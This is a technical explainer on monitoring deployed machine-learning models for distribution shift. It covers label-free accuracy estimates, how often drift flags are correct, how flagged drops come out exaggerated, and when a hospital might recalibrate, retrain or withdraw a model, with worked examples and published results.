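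With a tolerance of zero and a nominal limit of 5%, the filter wrongly cleared the model in 1.8% of tests on shifted satellite images and 3.1% of tests on shifted cell images, though the second figure is uncertain by almost 9 points. In the about 8,400 satellite tests where the model had lost more than 3 points of accuracy, the filter never cleared it. These tests were far from independent, because all of the nearly 29,000 satellite tests reused the same 46 sets of user data and three trained models.

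The 5% limit holds only if the estimated probabilities are as accurate in the target data as in the source, or if the user knows how far off they are. Suppose the filter estimates an accuracy of 85% in the source and 83% at the second hospital, where the true accuracy is 78%. The estimated drop is only 2 points, so with a tolerance of 5 points and enough unlabelled patients, the filter will almost certainly clear the model even though its accuracy has fallen by 7 points.

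Pouget and colleagues suggest collecting a small labelled sample from the user to correct the tolerance. Here the filter overestimates accuracy by 5 points in the target and not at all in the source, so the correction lowers the tolerance from 5 points to 0, and the filter no longer clears the model. But with 100 labelled patients, the correction could have a standard error of about 4 points, the same as measuring accuracy directly. The correction is more precise than direct measurement only if the estimated probabilities identify the model's errors well.

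### Estimating the drop

The simplest label-free estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence in its own predictions. It fails when the model stays confident while being wrong. In *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) gradually rotated two classes of simulated points away from their positions in a neural network's training data. The network's confidence differed from its accuracy by 35 percentage points on average.

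Chen and colleagues instead estimated how the population had changed. They assumed sparse joint shift, in which the outcome and a few inputs may change together, but the distribution of the remaining inputs given those stays the same. They search for weights that make the labelled source cases match the target inputs, then compute the weighted loss. The inputs that do not shift must carry enough information about the outcome, and the method cannot work if more than half of the inputs may shift.

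In one simulation, they raised the share of positive COVID-19 tests from 40% to 80% among older people and to 50% among younger ones. The model's accuracy fell by 15.5 points. Their method estimated a drop of 16.7 points, while a method that assumes label shift estimated 26.3 and one that assumes covariate shift estimated 1.6. They designed the simulation to satisfy their method's assumption. On real shifts between US states and between years, their method's typical error was 1.7 to 2.9 points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for the older methods.

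Another option is to carry labels over from similar cases, which Koebler and colleagues do in small steps. They match each new batch of cases to the previous one, choosing the matches that require the least total change in the inputs, and follow the chain of matches back to labelled source cases. This works if the shift is gradual and similar inputs in neighbouring batches have similar outcomes. The upper limit on the error grows with every step, so the estimate becomes less trustworthy over time.

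They tried it on a model trained on yearbook portraits from the early 1930s to classify men and women. Accuracy dipped after 1966, perhaps because young men had begun to wear their hair in styles similar to women's in the 1930s. Of the label-free estimates they compared, only theirs followed the dip, but it needed new labels to follow the later recovery.

The method has a built-in rule for requesting those labels. Its measure of uncertainty rises when the chains lead back to source cases with conflicting labels. When that measure passes a set threshold, the method requests labels for half of the current batch, choosing the cases that contribute most to the uncertainty. In simulations this took 10 to 15 rounds of labelling, compared with 22 to 35 when Koebler and colleagues chose cases at random, and both estimates were then within about 3 points of the true accuracy on average. Half a batch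 can still be a lot of labels, and in their experiment with handwritten digits it was 100 each time. If the home-visit programme began overnight, the inputs would still match the previous month's and the old labels would carry over, so the uncertainty would not rise and the method would not request new labels.

### Has the population changed, or the data pipeline?

Reweighting and carrying labels over rely on opposite assumptions, and Leest and colleagues show what happens when a user picks the wrong one. In their music-service example, reweighting is right if people are actually listening less, but if a failed database join only makes it look that way, the user should carry labels over instead. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of people leaving the service whom the model identifies with the share of its warnings that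 are correct.

| What changed | Assume no change in performance | Reweight source cases | Carry labels over |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join fails | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

In each row, the wrong method did worse than assuming that nothing had happened. When both changes occurred together, so did both methods.

They solve this by reproducing each change separately on labelled source data. If a join now fails for 30% more records, they blank the same columns in 30% of the source records and fill the gaps as the pipeline would. They reweight the source records to match current users on the columns that the fault did not affect, run the model, and compare its predictions with the known labels. They then run the model again without the fault to estimate how much a repair would improve its predictions.

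With missing data in twelve benchmark datasets, the combined method's average error in estimated accuracy was 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for reweighting alone and 3.4 for assuming no change. In the music data, the average errors were 3.0, 4.9 and 13.5 points, respectively. However, assuming no change gave a slightly more accurate estimate of the F1 score of a loan model with missing data.

These experiments assume that engineers have correctly identified each fault, for instance from logs of failed joins. When several faults occurred at once, the error grew as the share of identified faults fell. The method also needs outcomes to stay the same for similar users. In a twelve-week demonstration on the music data, it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of people leaving nearly doubled. The cause is unknown, but performance fell that week even without the faults the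 team had added.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

If outcomes change but inputs do not, all the label-free methods fail. A disagreement test flags the hospital no more often than its false-alarm rate, the Suitability Filter classifies the model as suitable, and the estimated drop in performance is about zero. A larger unlabelled sample makes the last two results look more certain.

When the inputs change without reducing the model's performance, a disagreement test may still raise an alarm because the new patients are unusual. A reweighted estimate can correctly show that performance has not dropped, provided the source data include enough similar patients.

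An estimate based on the wrong assumption can be too low or too high, as with the estimates of 1.6 and 26.3 points for the same 15.5-point drop. A confidence interval does not reveal this error because it covers only sampling error. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the errors of the two older methods hardly fell as the samples grew. A hospital that does not know which assumption holds would do better to report the result under each, such as the 19.2% and 22% above, than to report only one with a narrow interval.

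### When are a few random labels better?

A random sample of labelled cases measures the target risk under any kind of shift, and its error is easy to calculate. If the risk is *r* and a label-free estimate is typically off by *b*, then *n* random labels do equally well when √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*) = *b*, which gives

*n* = *r*(1 − *r*)/*b*²

When the risk is 20%, a label-free estimate with a standard error of 5 points is as precise as an estimate from 64 labels, and one with a standard error of 2 points is as precise as an estimate from 400. The next table applies this calculation to the published results, using the same risk. The last three rows are adjusted because those studies reported average absolute errors, which are somewhat smaller than standard errors.

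| Label-free estimate of accuracy | Typical error, in points | Random labels with the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse joint shift, health insurance | 1.7 | 550 |
| Sparse joint shift, employment | 2.9 | 190 |
| Separating population change from faults, twelve datasets | 1.7 | 350 |
| Separating population change from faults, music service | 3.0 | 120 |
| Matching step by step, rotating digits | 9.9 | 10 |

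At a risk of 50%, the numbers of labels would be about 1.6 times as large. The best label-free estimates are therefore as accurate as estimates from several hundred labels, more than the second hospital has, but only in settings like those where researchers tested them. The hospital cannot tell from unlabelled data whether its setting is similar enough. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), the better of two methods was usually off by less than 10 points. About 60 random labels would give a 95% interval with a half-width of 10 points.

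The hospital can also use a small labelled sample to check a label-free estimate, but only roughly. With 100 labels and a risk of 20%, the estimate must be too optimistic by about 10 percentage points for the hospital to have an 80% chance of noticing.

The labelled cases do have to be chosen at random. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of people in high-income areas, who can attend medical appointments more easily and so are more likely to have a recorded outcome. Cases chosen for labelling because the model is uncertain about them are also unrepresentative. They are mostly hard cases, so their plain average would overstate the risk. A hospital that has labels for a random sample of patients can also combine them with data from its many unlabelled patients, as prediction-powered monitoring does.

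If labels are scarce only because they are expensive, as when a radiologist has to read each X-ray again, a service can still have 100 randomly chosen X-rays labeled this week and has little reason to rely on a label-free estimate alone. Other labels, such as loan defaults, take time to arrive, and spending more does not speed them up. Until they arrive, a label-free method may provide the only warning of a covariate shift, and an outcome shift can go unnoticed.

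## What may be inferred from a flag or from its absence?

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags 5% of the models that have not become worse. This differs from the share of flags that are false, which also depends on the test's power and on the base rate, the proportion of checks in which performance has really dropped.

### How many flags are correct?

Suppose hospitals run 1,000 checks, each on 100 new patients. In 100 of the checks (10%) the model's accuracy has fallen by 5 points, and in the other 900 it has not changed. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags 45 of the 900. With a power of 41%, it also flags 41 of the 100 real drops, so 41 of the 86 flags, or 48%, are correct. With larger samples and a power of 80%, 80 of 125 flags, or 64%, are correct. In general, for a base rate *π* and a false-alarm rate *α*,

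share of flags that are correct = *π* × power / [*π* × power + (1 − *π*) × *α*]

Colquhoun (2014) does the 80% calculation for a series of drug tests in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, and compares it with medical screening. If 1% of people have a condition, and a test detects 80% of those who have it and clears 95% of everyone else, 86% of its positive results are false. The next table shows how strongly the answer depends on the base rate.

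| Checks with a real drop | Correct flags, 41% power | Correct flags, 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 14% |
| 10% | 48% | 64% |
| 50% | 89% | 94% |

Most flags are false when the base rate of shift is below *α*/(power + *α*), a threshold derived in *The Certainty Bound* (2026). At *α* = 0.05, the threshold is 5.9% with 80% power and 10.9% with 41% power.

A result that barely triggers a flag is weaker evidence than a typical flagged result. In Colquhoun's simulations with a 10% base rate, 76% of results with p-values between 0.045 and 0.05 were false positives. The second hospital's 22 errors were the fewest that could trigger a flag. Exactly 22 errors would occur in 8.5% of samples if the true error rate were 20% and in 1.7% if it were 15%. The chance that the drop is real is therefore a little over a third if the base rate is 10%.

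### How uncertain is the 10%?

Colquhoun's 10% base rate was a guess, and Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015) called it wholly unrealistic in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*. They asked eleven senior physiologists how often their own hypotheses had proved right, and the answers ranged from 50% to 90%. They admit that this evidence is somewhat circular, because the physiologists had judged their hypotheses by significance tests. At 80% power, a base rate of 55% is enough to reduce the share of flags that are false to 5%.

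For deployed models, the base rate of performance drops depends on how large a drop must be to count. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists examination?* cites a review in which 80% of algorithms did worse on external data, but only 24% did worse by more than 10%. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, another review, reports 77 such comparisons, with changes in performance ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% reduction.

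Whether a model's performance declines over time depends on the setting. In 2022, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* reported a decline in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading that figure as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. Every fraud detector in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), including the retrained ones, got worse over four successive periods. By contrast, *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), which studied forecasts of computers' processor and memory use, found no general gradual decline across 16 series, although errors jumped in some weeks.

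A hospital that has just adopted a model from elsewhere might reasonably assume a 50% base rate of shift, while one that rechecks a stable model every month might assume 1%. The same flag would then be correct 89% of the time at the first hospital and 8% at the second.

The formula also assumes that all real drops are equally easy to detect, which *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) criticizes as unrealistic. Suppose half the real drops are 2 points and half are 10. The test detects about 15% of the small ones and 83% of the large ones, for an average power of 49%. At a base rate of 10%, 52% of flags are correct, and 85% of those correct flags come from the large drops.

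What counts as a correct flag depends on the null hypothesis. Nearly every flag from a test for any change is correct, but the change may be too small to matter. A test with a 5-point tolerance rejects only if there are at least 28 errors in 100 patients, and a model that still errs on 15% of patients makes that many in only 0.06% of samples. Flags from this test are therefore rarely due to an unchanged model, but it misses more real drops in accuracy than a test for any change does.

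### Why the drop looks too large after a flag

Under the normal approximation, the test on 100 patients flags an observed drop of more than 5.9 points. If the true drop is 5 points, every flagged sample therefore overstates it. Let *Δ* be the true drop, *s* the standard deviation of the observed drop, and *c* the smallest drop that triggers a flag. The average observed drop in flagged samples is

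*Δ* + *s* × *φ*(*z*)/(1 − *Φ*(*z*)), where *z* = (*c* − *Δ*)/*s*

Here *φ* is the standard normal density and *Φ* is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. With *Δ* = 5, *s* = 4 and *c* = 5.9, *z* is 0.22 and the average is 5 + 4 × 0.94, or about 8.8 points.

| True drop, in points | Chance of a flag | Average observed drop in flagged samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 7.4 |
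| 2 | 15% | 7.8 |
| 5 | 41% | 8.8 |
| 10 | 83% | 11.3 |

A flagged estimate of about 8 points is therefore typical of a small drop, a moderate one or none at all.

When the true drop is 5 points, the estimated drop averages 5 points over all samples and 2.3 points over unflagged ones. The estimate is therefore unbiased overall, and the bias comes from considering only the estimates that trigger a flag. This selection also affects confidence bounds. A one-sided 95% lower bound exceeds the true drop in 5% of all samples, but all of those samples are flagged, so it does so in about 12% of flagged samples.

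In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call the average overstatement the exaggeration ratio. It is about 1.8 for the 5-point drop. For a two-sided test with 80% power they calculate a ratio of 1.12, and they find that problems start when power is below 50%. One of their examples is a study of 2,972 people which reported that attractive parents were 8 points more likely to have a girl. Other research suggested that any true difference was well below 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, significant results from a study of that size would overstate it eightfold on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

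They insist that the assumed true effect must come from outside the study. If the second hospital used its own 7-point estimate, it would calculate a power of 61% and underestimate the exaggeration. It could instead use drops measured at other hospitals that adopted the model.

Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, argues that such calculations do not help researchers design studies or interpret results. Lakens accepts that significant results are inflated, but would rather teach people about critical effect sizes, the smallest effects that can be significant. For the second hospital, the critical effect size is 7 points, because the exact test needs 22 errors, and finding it requires no guess about the true drop. Gelman replied that Type S and M calculations are still worth doing routinely when people select results by significance. The critical effect size gives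 a hospital a quick warning that a flagged estimate may be exaggerated, but working out how large the exaggeration might be requires assuming a true drop.

### Choosing the worst group is a separate bias

An estimate can also be too large, even without a test, when an analyst picks a subgroup because it looks bad and then measures its decline on the same patients. If a model's performance has not changed in any of twenty groups of 100 patients, the worst-looking group will still appear to have lost 6.7 points on average.

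SHIFT avoids this bias by splitting the data, but it still exaggerates the shift in flagged samples, because the flag and the estimate both come from the testing part. In the earlier example of 40 older patients with kidney disease, the test rejected only if there were at least 18 errors. If their true error rate had risen by 25 points, flagged samples would show an average rise of about 28 points. The exaggeration is small because the test had 79% power.

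### Fresh data or a correction?

The simplest remedy is to estimate the drop again from new patients. If the true drop is still 5 points, a second sample of 100 will show 5 points on average. The hospital should not pool the two samples, because including the flagged one would raise the average to 6.9. Collecting another 100 outcomes takes time, and the new estimate's 90% interval still extends 6.6 points to either side.

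Fresh data also help show whether the flag was correct. With a base rate of 10% and a power of 41%, a second flag raises the chance of a real drop from 48% to 88%. If the second sample produces no flag, the chance falls only from 48% to 36%, because the test misses most real drops of this size.

An analyst can correct a flagged estimate without new patients by finding the true drop at which flagged samples would, on average, show the observed drop. This correction reduces a flagged estimate of 10 points to about 7.8. However, the second hospital's estimate of 7 points is less than the 7.4 that false alarms show on average, so the correction would put its true drop below zero. Corrected estimates avoid the systematic exaggeration but vary much more from sample to sample.

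The hospital could also combine its estimate with earlier experience. If drops at similar hospitals averaged 2 points with a standard deviation of 3, weighting the two sources by their precision would reduce the estimated drop from 7 points to 3.7. The combined estimate is more stable, but it requires records from comparable hospitals and would understate the drop at a hospital where it is unusually large.

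### What an unflagged result means

Suppose the model had been right for 82 of the 100 patients. The test would not reject an accuracy of 85%, with an exact p-value of 0.24. But the usual 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 74.5% to 89.5%, so accuracy could have risen by 4.5 points or fallen by 10.5. The Wilson interval runs from 73.3% to 88.3%.

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, consider misreading non-significant results a far greater problem than misreading significant ones. In the 1,000 checks above, the test misses 59 of the 100 real drops and correctly leaves 855 models unflagged, so a missing flag lowers the chance of a 5-point drop only from 10% to 6.5%. With 80% power, the chance would fall to 2.3%. In both cases, most unflagged models are fine mainly because most models were fine to begin with.

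An unflagged result can even be slight evidence for a drop in accuracy. Eighteen errors in 100 did not raise a flag, but they are 1.2 times as probable if the true accuracy is 80% as they are if it is 85%. They therefore raise the probability of a 5-point drop from, say, 10% to about 12%. The hospital loses this information if it records only "no drift detected".

A check can fail to flag a real problem. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues* by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, infrastructure bugs degraded some of Claude's responses in August and September 2025, but the company's evaluations did not capture the degradation users were reporting. Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. One bug initially affected only 0.8% of requests to one model.

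Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes problems with its coding tool in 2026. Weeks of internal testing showed no regression from an instruction to write shorter answers, but engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. A separate bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Adding cases to a noisy evaluation can make it more sensitive, but cannot reveal a fault in situations the evaluation never covers.

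An unflagged result is more useful when reported with its interval, or with the smallest drop the test had an 80% chance of detecting, which is about 9.5 points for 100 patients. To show that any drop is within the tolerance, the hospital has to run a non-inferiority test and reject the null hypothesis that the drop exceeds the tolerance.

### What does each rejection establish?

The table lists what the hospital may conclude if a rejection is not a false alarm and the test's assumptions hold.

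| Rejected null hypothesis | What follows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Source and target inputs have the same distribution | The inputs differ | Whether performance or outcomes have changed |
| The target risk is no higher than the source risk | Performance has fallen | Whether the drop is large enough to matter |
| The drop is no larger than the tolerance | Performance has fallen by more than the tolerance | Which patients are affected |
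| No sizeable subgroup has lost more than the tolerance to a given kind of shift | At least one has | Exactly who belongs to it, and whether overall performance has fallen |

A drop in performance beyond the tolerance does not imply that the inputs have changed, since an outcome shift alone could cause it. Harm to a subgroup does not imply an overall drop, because other patients may have benefited.

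None of these rejections identifies a cause. Even a test that attributes the harm to an outcome shift cannot distinguish a home-visit programme that keeps patients well from a change in the hospital's criteria for recording a return visit as unplanned, because both change the recorded outcome for the same inputs. SHIFT's second stage can rule out some explanations but cannot confirm any.

Singh and colleagues note that when SHIFT highlights the same variable for both covariate and outcome shift, the variable's definition may have changed. Emergency visits fitted this pattern in their readmission study. After they corrected a difference in how the two hospitals had extracted that variable, the covariate test no longer rejected. This supports their explanation, but the lack of a rejection does not prove that all the harm from covariate shift has gone.

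## What may a practitioner do after a flag?

A flag that has about an even chance of being correct may justify checking a data feed but not a new model. The possible responses differ in cost, the number of labelled cases they need, and the harm they do if the flag is false. The table lists them roughly in order of how much evidence each needs. The numbers are only guides, and the calculations and studies behind them follow.

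| Response | What justifies it | Labelled target cases |
|---|---|---|
| Check the data pipeline | Any flag, including one from inputs alone | None |
| Label a random sample | A flag, if the result could change what the hospital does next | 100 to several hundred |
| Restrict the model's use | Poor accuracy in a group that staff can recognize | Dozens from that group |
| Recalibrate | Predicted risks that are too high or too low overall | About 100 or more |
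| Retrain | Changed links between individual inputs and the outcome | Often 1,000 or more |
| Withdraw the model | Worse results with the model than without it | Depends on the harm at stake |

Restricting or withdrawing a model does not require estimating any new parameters. If the possible harm is severe, a hospital can therefore do either on weak evidence and reverse the decision later.

### Check the data before changing the model

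The readmission study by Singh and colleagues shows why it helps to check the data pipeline first. SHIFT, their subgroup test, pointed to the number of emergency visits, and the team found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. Once they corrected the extraction, the covariate test no longer rejected. The correction needed no new labels or model. If the hospital had retrained instead, the new model would have learned from the faulty variable and could have failed when someone later corrected the extraction. The published result is a change in a p-value, though, so it does not show how much accuracy the correction restored.

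*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similarly cautious automatic procedure. It retrains only if a detector has flagged a change, at least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels (about 1,900 labelled cases with the default settings), and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If the detector has flagged a change but another condition fails, the procedure alerts a person and keeps the old model running. A separate check tests for corrupted inputs, such as a variable stuck at one value.

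If the pipeline is sound, the next step after a flag based only on inputs is to label a random sample. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, repeats earlier advice not to update a model before measuring its performance in the new data.

The second hospital has already measured the model's performance and could consider restricting its use. The model was wrong for 18 of its 60 patients aged 65 or over. That is weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged error rate of 25% would produce 18 or more errors in over a fifth of samples of this size. The hospital can still stop using the model for older patients without showing a change, but it has to judge whether an error rate of about 30% is acceptable, given how well clinicians would do without the model.

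### Why a small sample may support one new parameter

Suppose the readmission model calculates each patient's log-odds of returning as an intercept plus a weighted sum of 20 inputs. It predicts that 30 of 100 patients will return, but only 20 do, perhaps because of the home-visit programme. The simplest repair, recalibration in the large, changes only the intercept, which lowers everyone's log-odds by the same amount. If the patients have similar risks, the change is

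ln(0.2/0.8) − ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.54

The estimate's standard error is about 1/√(*n* *r*(1 − *r*)), where *n* is the number of patients and *r* is the share who return. Here that is 1/√(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.25, so the 95% interval runs from −1.03 to −0.05. The hospital can be fairly confident that it should lower the predicted risks, but not about how much to lower them.

A full refit estimates all 21 parameters again, and each adds its own error. If the hospital re-estimates *k* parameters, the standard error of a typical patient's log-odds is roughly

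√(*k*/(*n* *r*(1 − *r*)))

With 21 parameters, the standard error is 1.15 on the log-odds scale. For a patient with a true risk of 20%, predictions within one standard error range from 16% to 24% after the intercept update and from 7% to 44% after the refit. Even the refit's wide range is optimistic, because the formula assumes a large sample and only 20 patients returned. A refit as precise as the intercept update would need 21 times as many patients, or 2,100.

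A refit can still be better if the old weights are badly wrong. Suppose they leave a typical patient's log-odds off by 0.5 even after the intercept update. The refit's extra variance, 20/(0.16*n*), falls below the squared error of 0.5² once *n* exceeds 500, so refitting becomes better at about 500 patients. If the error is half as large, the threshold rises to 2,000 patients.

The hospital also has to choose the right parameter to adjust. If the home-visit programme reaches only older patients, lowering the intercept for everyone would correct the average predicted risk but make younger patients' predicted risks too low. Adjusting the predictions for older patients alone also takes only one parameter, but the hospital has to know to look for a change in that group.

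*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a review of 70 guidance papers, finds that recalibration is often enough for small differences, while larger ones may call for re-estimating individual weights. *Learning from drops*, a 2026 review of cancer blood tests, adds that the choice should also depend on how much data is available. If the model still ranks patients well but its predicted risks are systematically off, a conservative update may be enough.

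### Letting a test choose the update

Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, turn this choice into a series of tests. Each one checks whether a full refit fits the new data significantly better than a simpler option:

1. Compare the refit with the original model. If it is not significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the refit with a model that has only a new intercept. If it is not significantly better, adopt the new intercept.
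3. Otherwise, compare the refit with a model that has a new intercept and a new slope, a single factor that multiplies all the old weights. If it is not significantly better, adopt that model. If it is, adopt the refit.

They tried the procedure on three clinical models. The table also gives the calibration slope after a full refit, corrected for fitting and testing the model on the same patients. A slope below 1 means the refitted model's predictions are too extreme for new patients.

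| Model | New patients | Choice with all of them | Slope after full refit | Choice in small samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk prostate cancer | 278 | New intercept | 0.86 | New intercept, nearly always |
| Death after brain injury | 822 | Full refit | 0.96 | Mostly the original or a recalibrated model |
| Serious bacterial infection in children | 2,019 | Full refit | 0.94 | The original in 65% of samples, a refit in 30% |

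In the data used to build the prostate model, 20% of patients had low-risk cancer, compared with 49% in the new group, which came from a screening programme. The old weights were right on average, so a new intercept was enough. Refitting on the first 100 patients gave a slope of only 0.76. In the brain injury data, refitting on the first 200 gave 0.82. Even where the procedure chose a full refit, the C statistic rose by only about 0.01 in both cases.

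The smallest samples had at least five patients with the outcome for each weight in the model, so a "small" sample meant about 70 patients for the prostate model but about 545 for the infection model. In simulations where no update was needed, the procedure changed the model in 7% or 8% of the smallest samples and 5% or 6% of the largest, close to its 5% limit. Its weights were also far more accurate than those of a full refit, but that comparison favours a cautious method because the original model was already correct.

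When data are few, the closed procedure can miss a change in a single parameter because its first test allows for changes in all of them. In the readmission example, a test of the intercept alone would detect the fall from 30% to 20% in about 60% of samples. By the usual large-sample approximation, the first step of the closed procedure would detect it in only about 20%. In the remaining samples, the hospital would keep a model that overstates the risk. A hospital that has reason in advance to suspect a change in the overall outcome rate should test the intercept directly.

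Repeated updating raises the same issue. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* reports that closed testing led to fewer updates than any other strategy compared. It had 24 quarterly opportunities to update the model, each with one quarter's data. It left the model unchanged 12 times, adjusted one or two parameters seven times, and refitted the model five times. Adding older data does not always help. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, which studied patients in hospital with COVID-19, describes the trade-off between a window short enough to follow changes and one large enough to fit a model. The team chose the latest 2,000 patients.

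### A targeted update in the insurance study

In their health insurance study, Singh and colleagues used SHIFT's results to repair the model. They trained a small model to correct the original predictions using the demographic variables that SHIFT had flagged, and applied it only to the affected subgroup in Louisiana. For comparison, they also retrained the original model for everyone on all the variables. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage.

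| Model | Everyone | Subgroup hurt by the shift | Subgroup hurt by general retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 | 59.0 | not reported |
| General retraining | 73.0 | 67.3 | 41.8 |
| Targeted update | 74.8 | 67.7 | 66.4 |

Both updates improved on the original model, but the evidence that one beats the other is weaker. Their overall 95% intervals overlap, at 72.8 to 76.8 for the targeted update and 71.0 to 75.0 for general retraining. This overlap does not prove that the two are equal, especially since the team evaluated both on the same people. A direct test of the difference would be more informative, but the published comparison gives only separate intervals.

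The largest gap is in the last column, where general retraining did worse than chance. The team found this subgroup by rerunning SHIFT to look for people harmed by retraining. Its intervals are very wide (24.6 to 59.2 and 46.8 to 83.6), which suggests it contains only a few dozen people. General retraining may well have harmed them, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

The study provides little evidence about acting on small samples. The update used 2,000 labelled people from Louisiana held out of the earlier tests, and the evaluation used another 2,440. The second hospital has 100 labelled patients in total. Such a hospital might use SHIFT to decide where to look, but it would still need far more data to train and check this kind of repair.

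The comparison also does not show that retraining was necessary. The share of people with public insurance was 19.9% in Nebraska and 40.4% in Louisiana, and a new intercept might partly correct for that difference. But a new intercept leaves the ranking of people unchanged, so it cannot raise the AUROC even if it makes the yes-or-no predictions more accurate. A comparison of accuracy that included simple recalibration would have been more useful to a hospital with few labels.

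### Does acting pay?

*When to Retrain* (2026) observes that research on drift detection has concentrated on whether a change occurred and has paid less attention to when a response is worth its cost. A simple calculation helps. Suppose acting costs *C* and averts a loss *L*, but only if the drop is real. If the probability of a real drop is *p*, acting pays on average when *pL* > *C*, or

*L* > *C*/*p*

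With 100 patients per check and a 10% base rate of 5-point drops, 48% of flags are correct, so acting on a flag is worthwhile when *L* exceeds about 2.1*C*. The next table shows the rule applied to other results.

| Result so far | Chance of a real drop | Acting pays if *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| No check yet | 10% | 10*C* |
| One check, no flag | 6.5% | 15.4*C* |
| One flag | 48% | 2.1*C* |
| A flag, then no flag | 36% | 2.8*C* |
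| Two flags | 88% | 1.1*C* |

The first test therefore affects the decision only if *L* is between 2.1 and 15.4 times *C*. Below that range the hospital should not act even after a flag, and above it the hospital should act even without one. Checking the pipeline takes so little effort that almost any flag justifies it. Withdrawing a useful model does much more harm, because every patient loses its benefit.

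The hospital should not calculate *L* directly from the flagged estimate. When the true drop is 5 points, the estimated drop averages 8.8 points in flagged samples of 100 patients, so *L* would look almost twice as large as it is. With a threshold of 2.1*C*, that error could easily reverse the decision.

Experiments on retraining also show that cost matters. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, report that methods that retrain after every detected shift work well when retraining is cheap but retrain far too often when it is expensive. They also give a rule for when retraining cannot pay. Let *α* be the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong, and let *G* be the most that one period's fresher training data can change the error rate. Over *T* periods, the best number of retrainings is at most

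*T* − √(*α*/*G*)

If this is below 1, the model should not be retrained at all. For a hospital with 100 patients a month, a 12-month horizon and *G* equal to half a percentage point, that happens when retraining costs more than about 60 errors. Because this is only an upper limit, retraining may not be worthwhile at lower costs either. Regol and colleagues describe their forecasting method as suited to limited data, by which they mean 10 to 20 past datasets and models, not 100 patients.

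Sadeghian and colleagues compared their three-response procedure with six alternatives on 13 data streams. When the cost of retraining was low, the best policies were those that retrained frequently. At higher costs, the new procedure beat detector-triggered retraining, periodic retraining and doing nothing on four streams, each within a limited range of costs. The new procedure retrained before any real change one-eighth to one-third as often as the policy that retrained after every detection.

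Their procedure also tests each new model on a fifth of incoming cases before using it for all of them, and can return to the old model. When retraining was counted as no worse than a single error, removing this safeguard improved results on 11 of the 13 streams. On the stream with corrupted data, which was designed to show the safeguard's value, the procedure returned to the old model but still did worse than policies that simply retrained. Caution is worthwhile when a mistaken retraining has serious consequences, and these streams did not include the clinical or legal ones that a hospital would face.

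### When are more labels worth buying?

The second hospital could wait for another 100 outcomes before acting, but this is worthwhile only if those outcomes could change its decision. If it repeats the same test, the last two rows of the table above show the two possible results, so the second test can change the decision only if *L* is between about 1.1*C* and 2.8*C*.

It is most valuable at 2.1*C*, where the hospital is undecided. A second flag has a probability of 22%, and acting only after one gains

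0.22 × (0.88 × 2.1*C* − *C*) ≈ 0.19*C*

on average. If the 100 new labels cost more than about a fifth as much as acting, they are not worth buying.

The hospital can get more from the same labels by abandoning the 5% threshold. If the error rate is either 15% or 20%, 18 or more errors in the second sample are evidence of a drop in accuracy, and 17 or fewer are evidence against it. Acting on 18 or more errors gains about 0.26*C*. The 5% test requires 22 because its threshold is set to limit false alarms and doesn't depend on how bad each kind of mistake is.

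The model may also harm patients during the wait. If the delay forfeits a tenth of *L*, the gain falls from 0.26*C* to about 0.18*C*, and it disappears if the delay forfeits more than about a third. Even certainty about the drop would be worth only about 0.52*C*, so spending more than that on further labels is not justified, however many they are.

*Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. It compares giving a more aggressive treatment only to patients with a predicted risk of at least 2% with giving it to everyone. At that threshold, correctly treating one patient is worth 49 unnecessary treatments. In a sample of 500 patients, using the model was better than treating everyone by the equivalent of 2 correctly treated patients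 per 1,000 decisions, but the 95% interval ran from −5.0 to 5.5.

A significance test would not reject the hypothesis that using the model and treating everyone are equally good. Sadatsafavi and colleagues would still use the model because it has the higher expected benefit, and they use the uncertainty to decide whether to collect more data. There was a 24% chance that treating everyone was better, and knowing for certain which strategy to use would gain an average of 0.5 more correctly treated patients per 1,000 decisions. For the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year, that would be 400 more patients.

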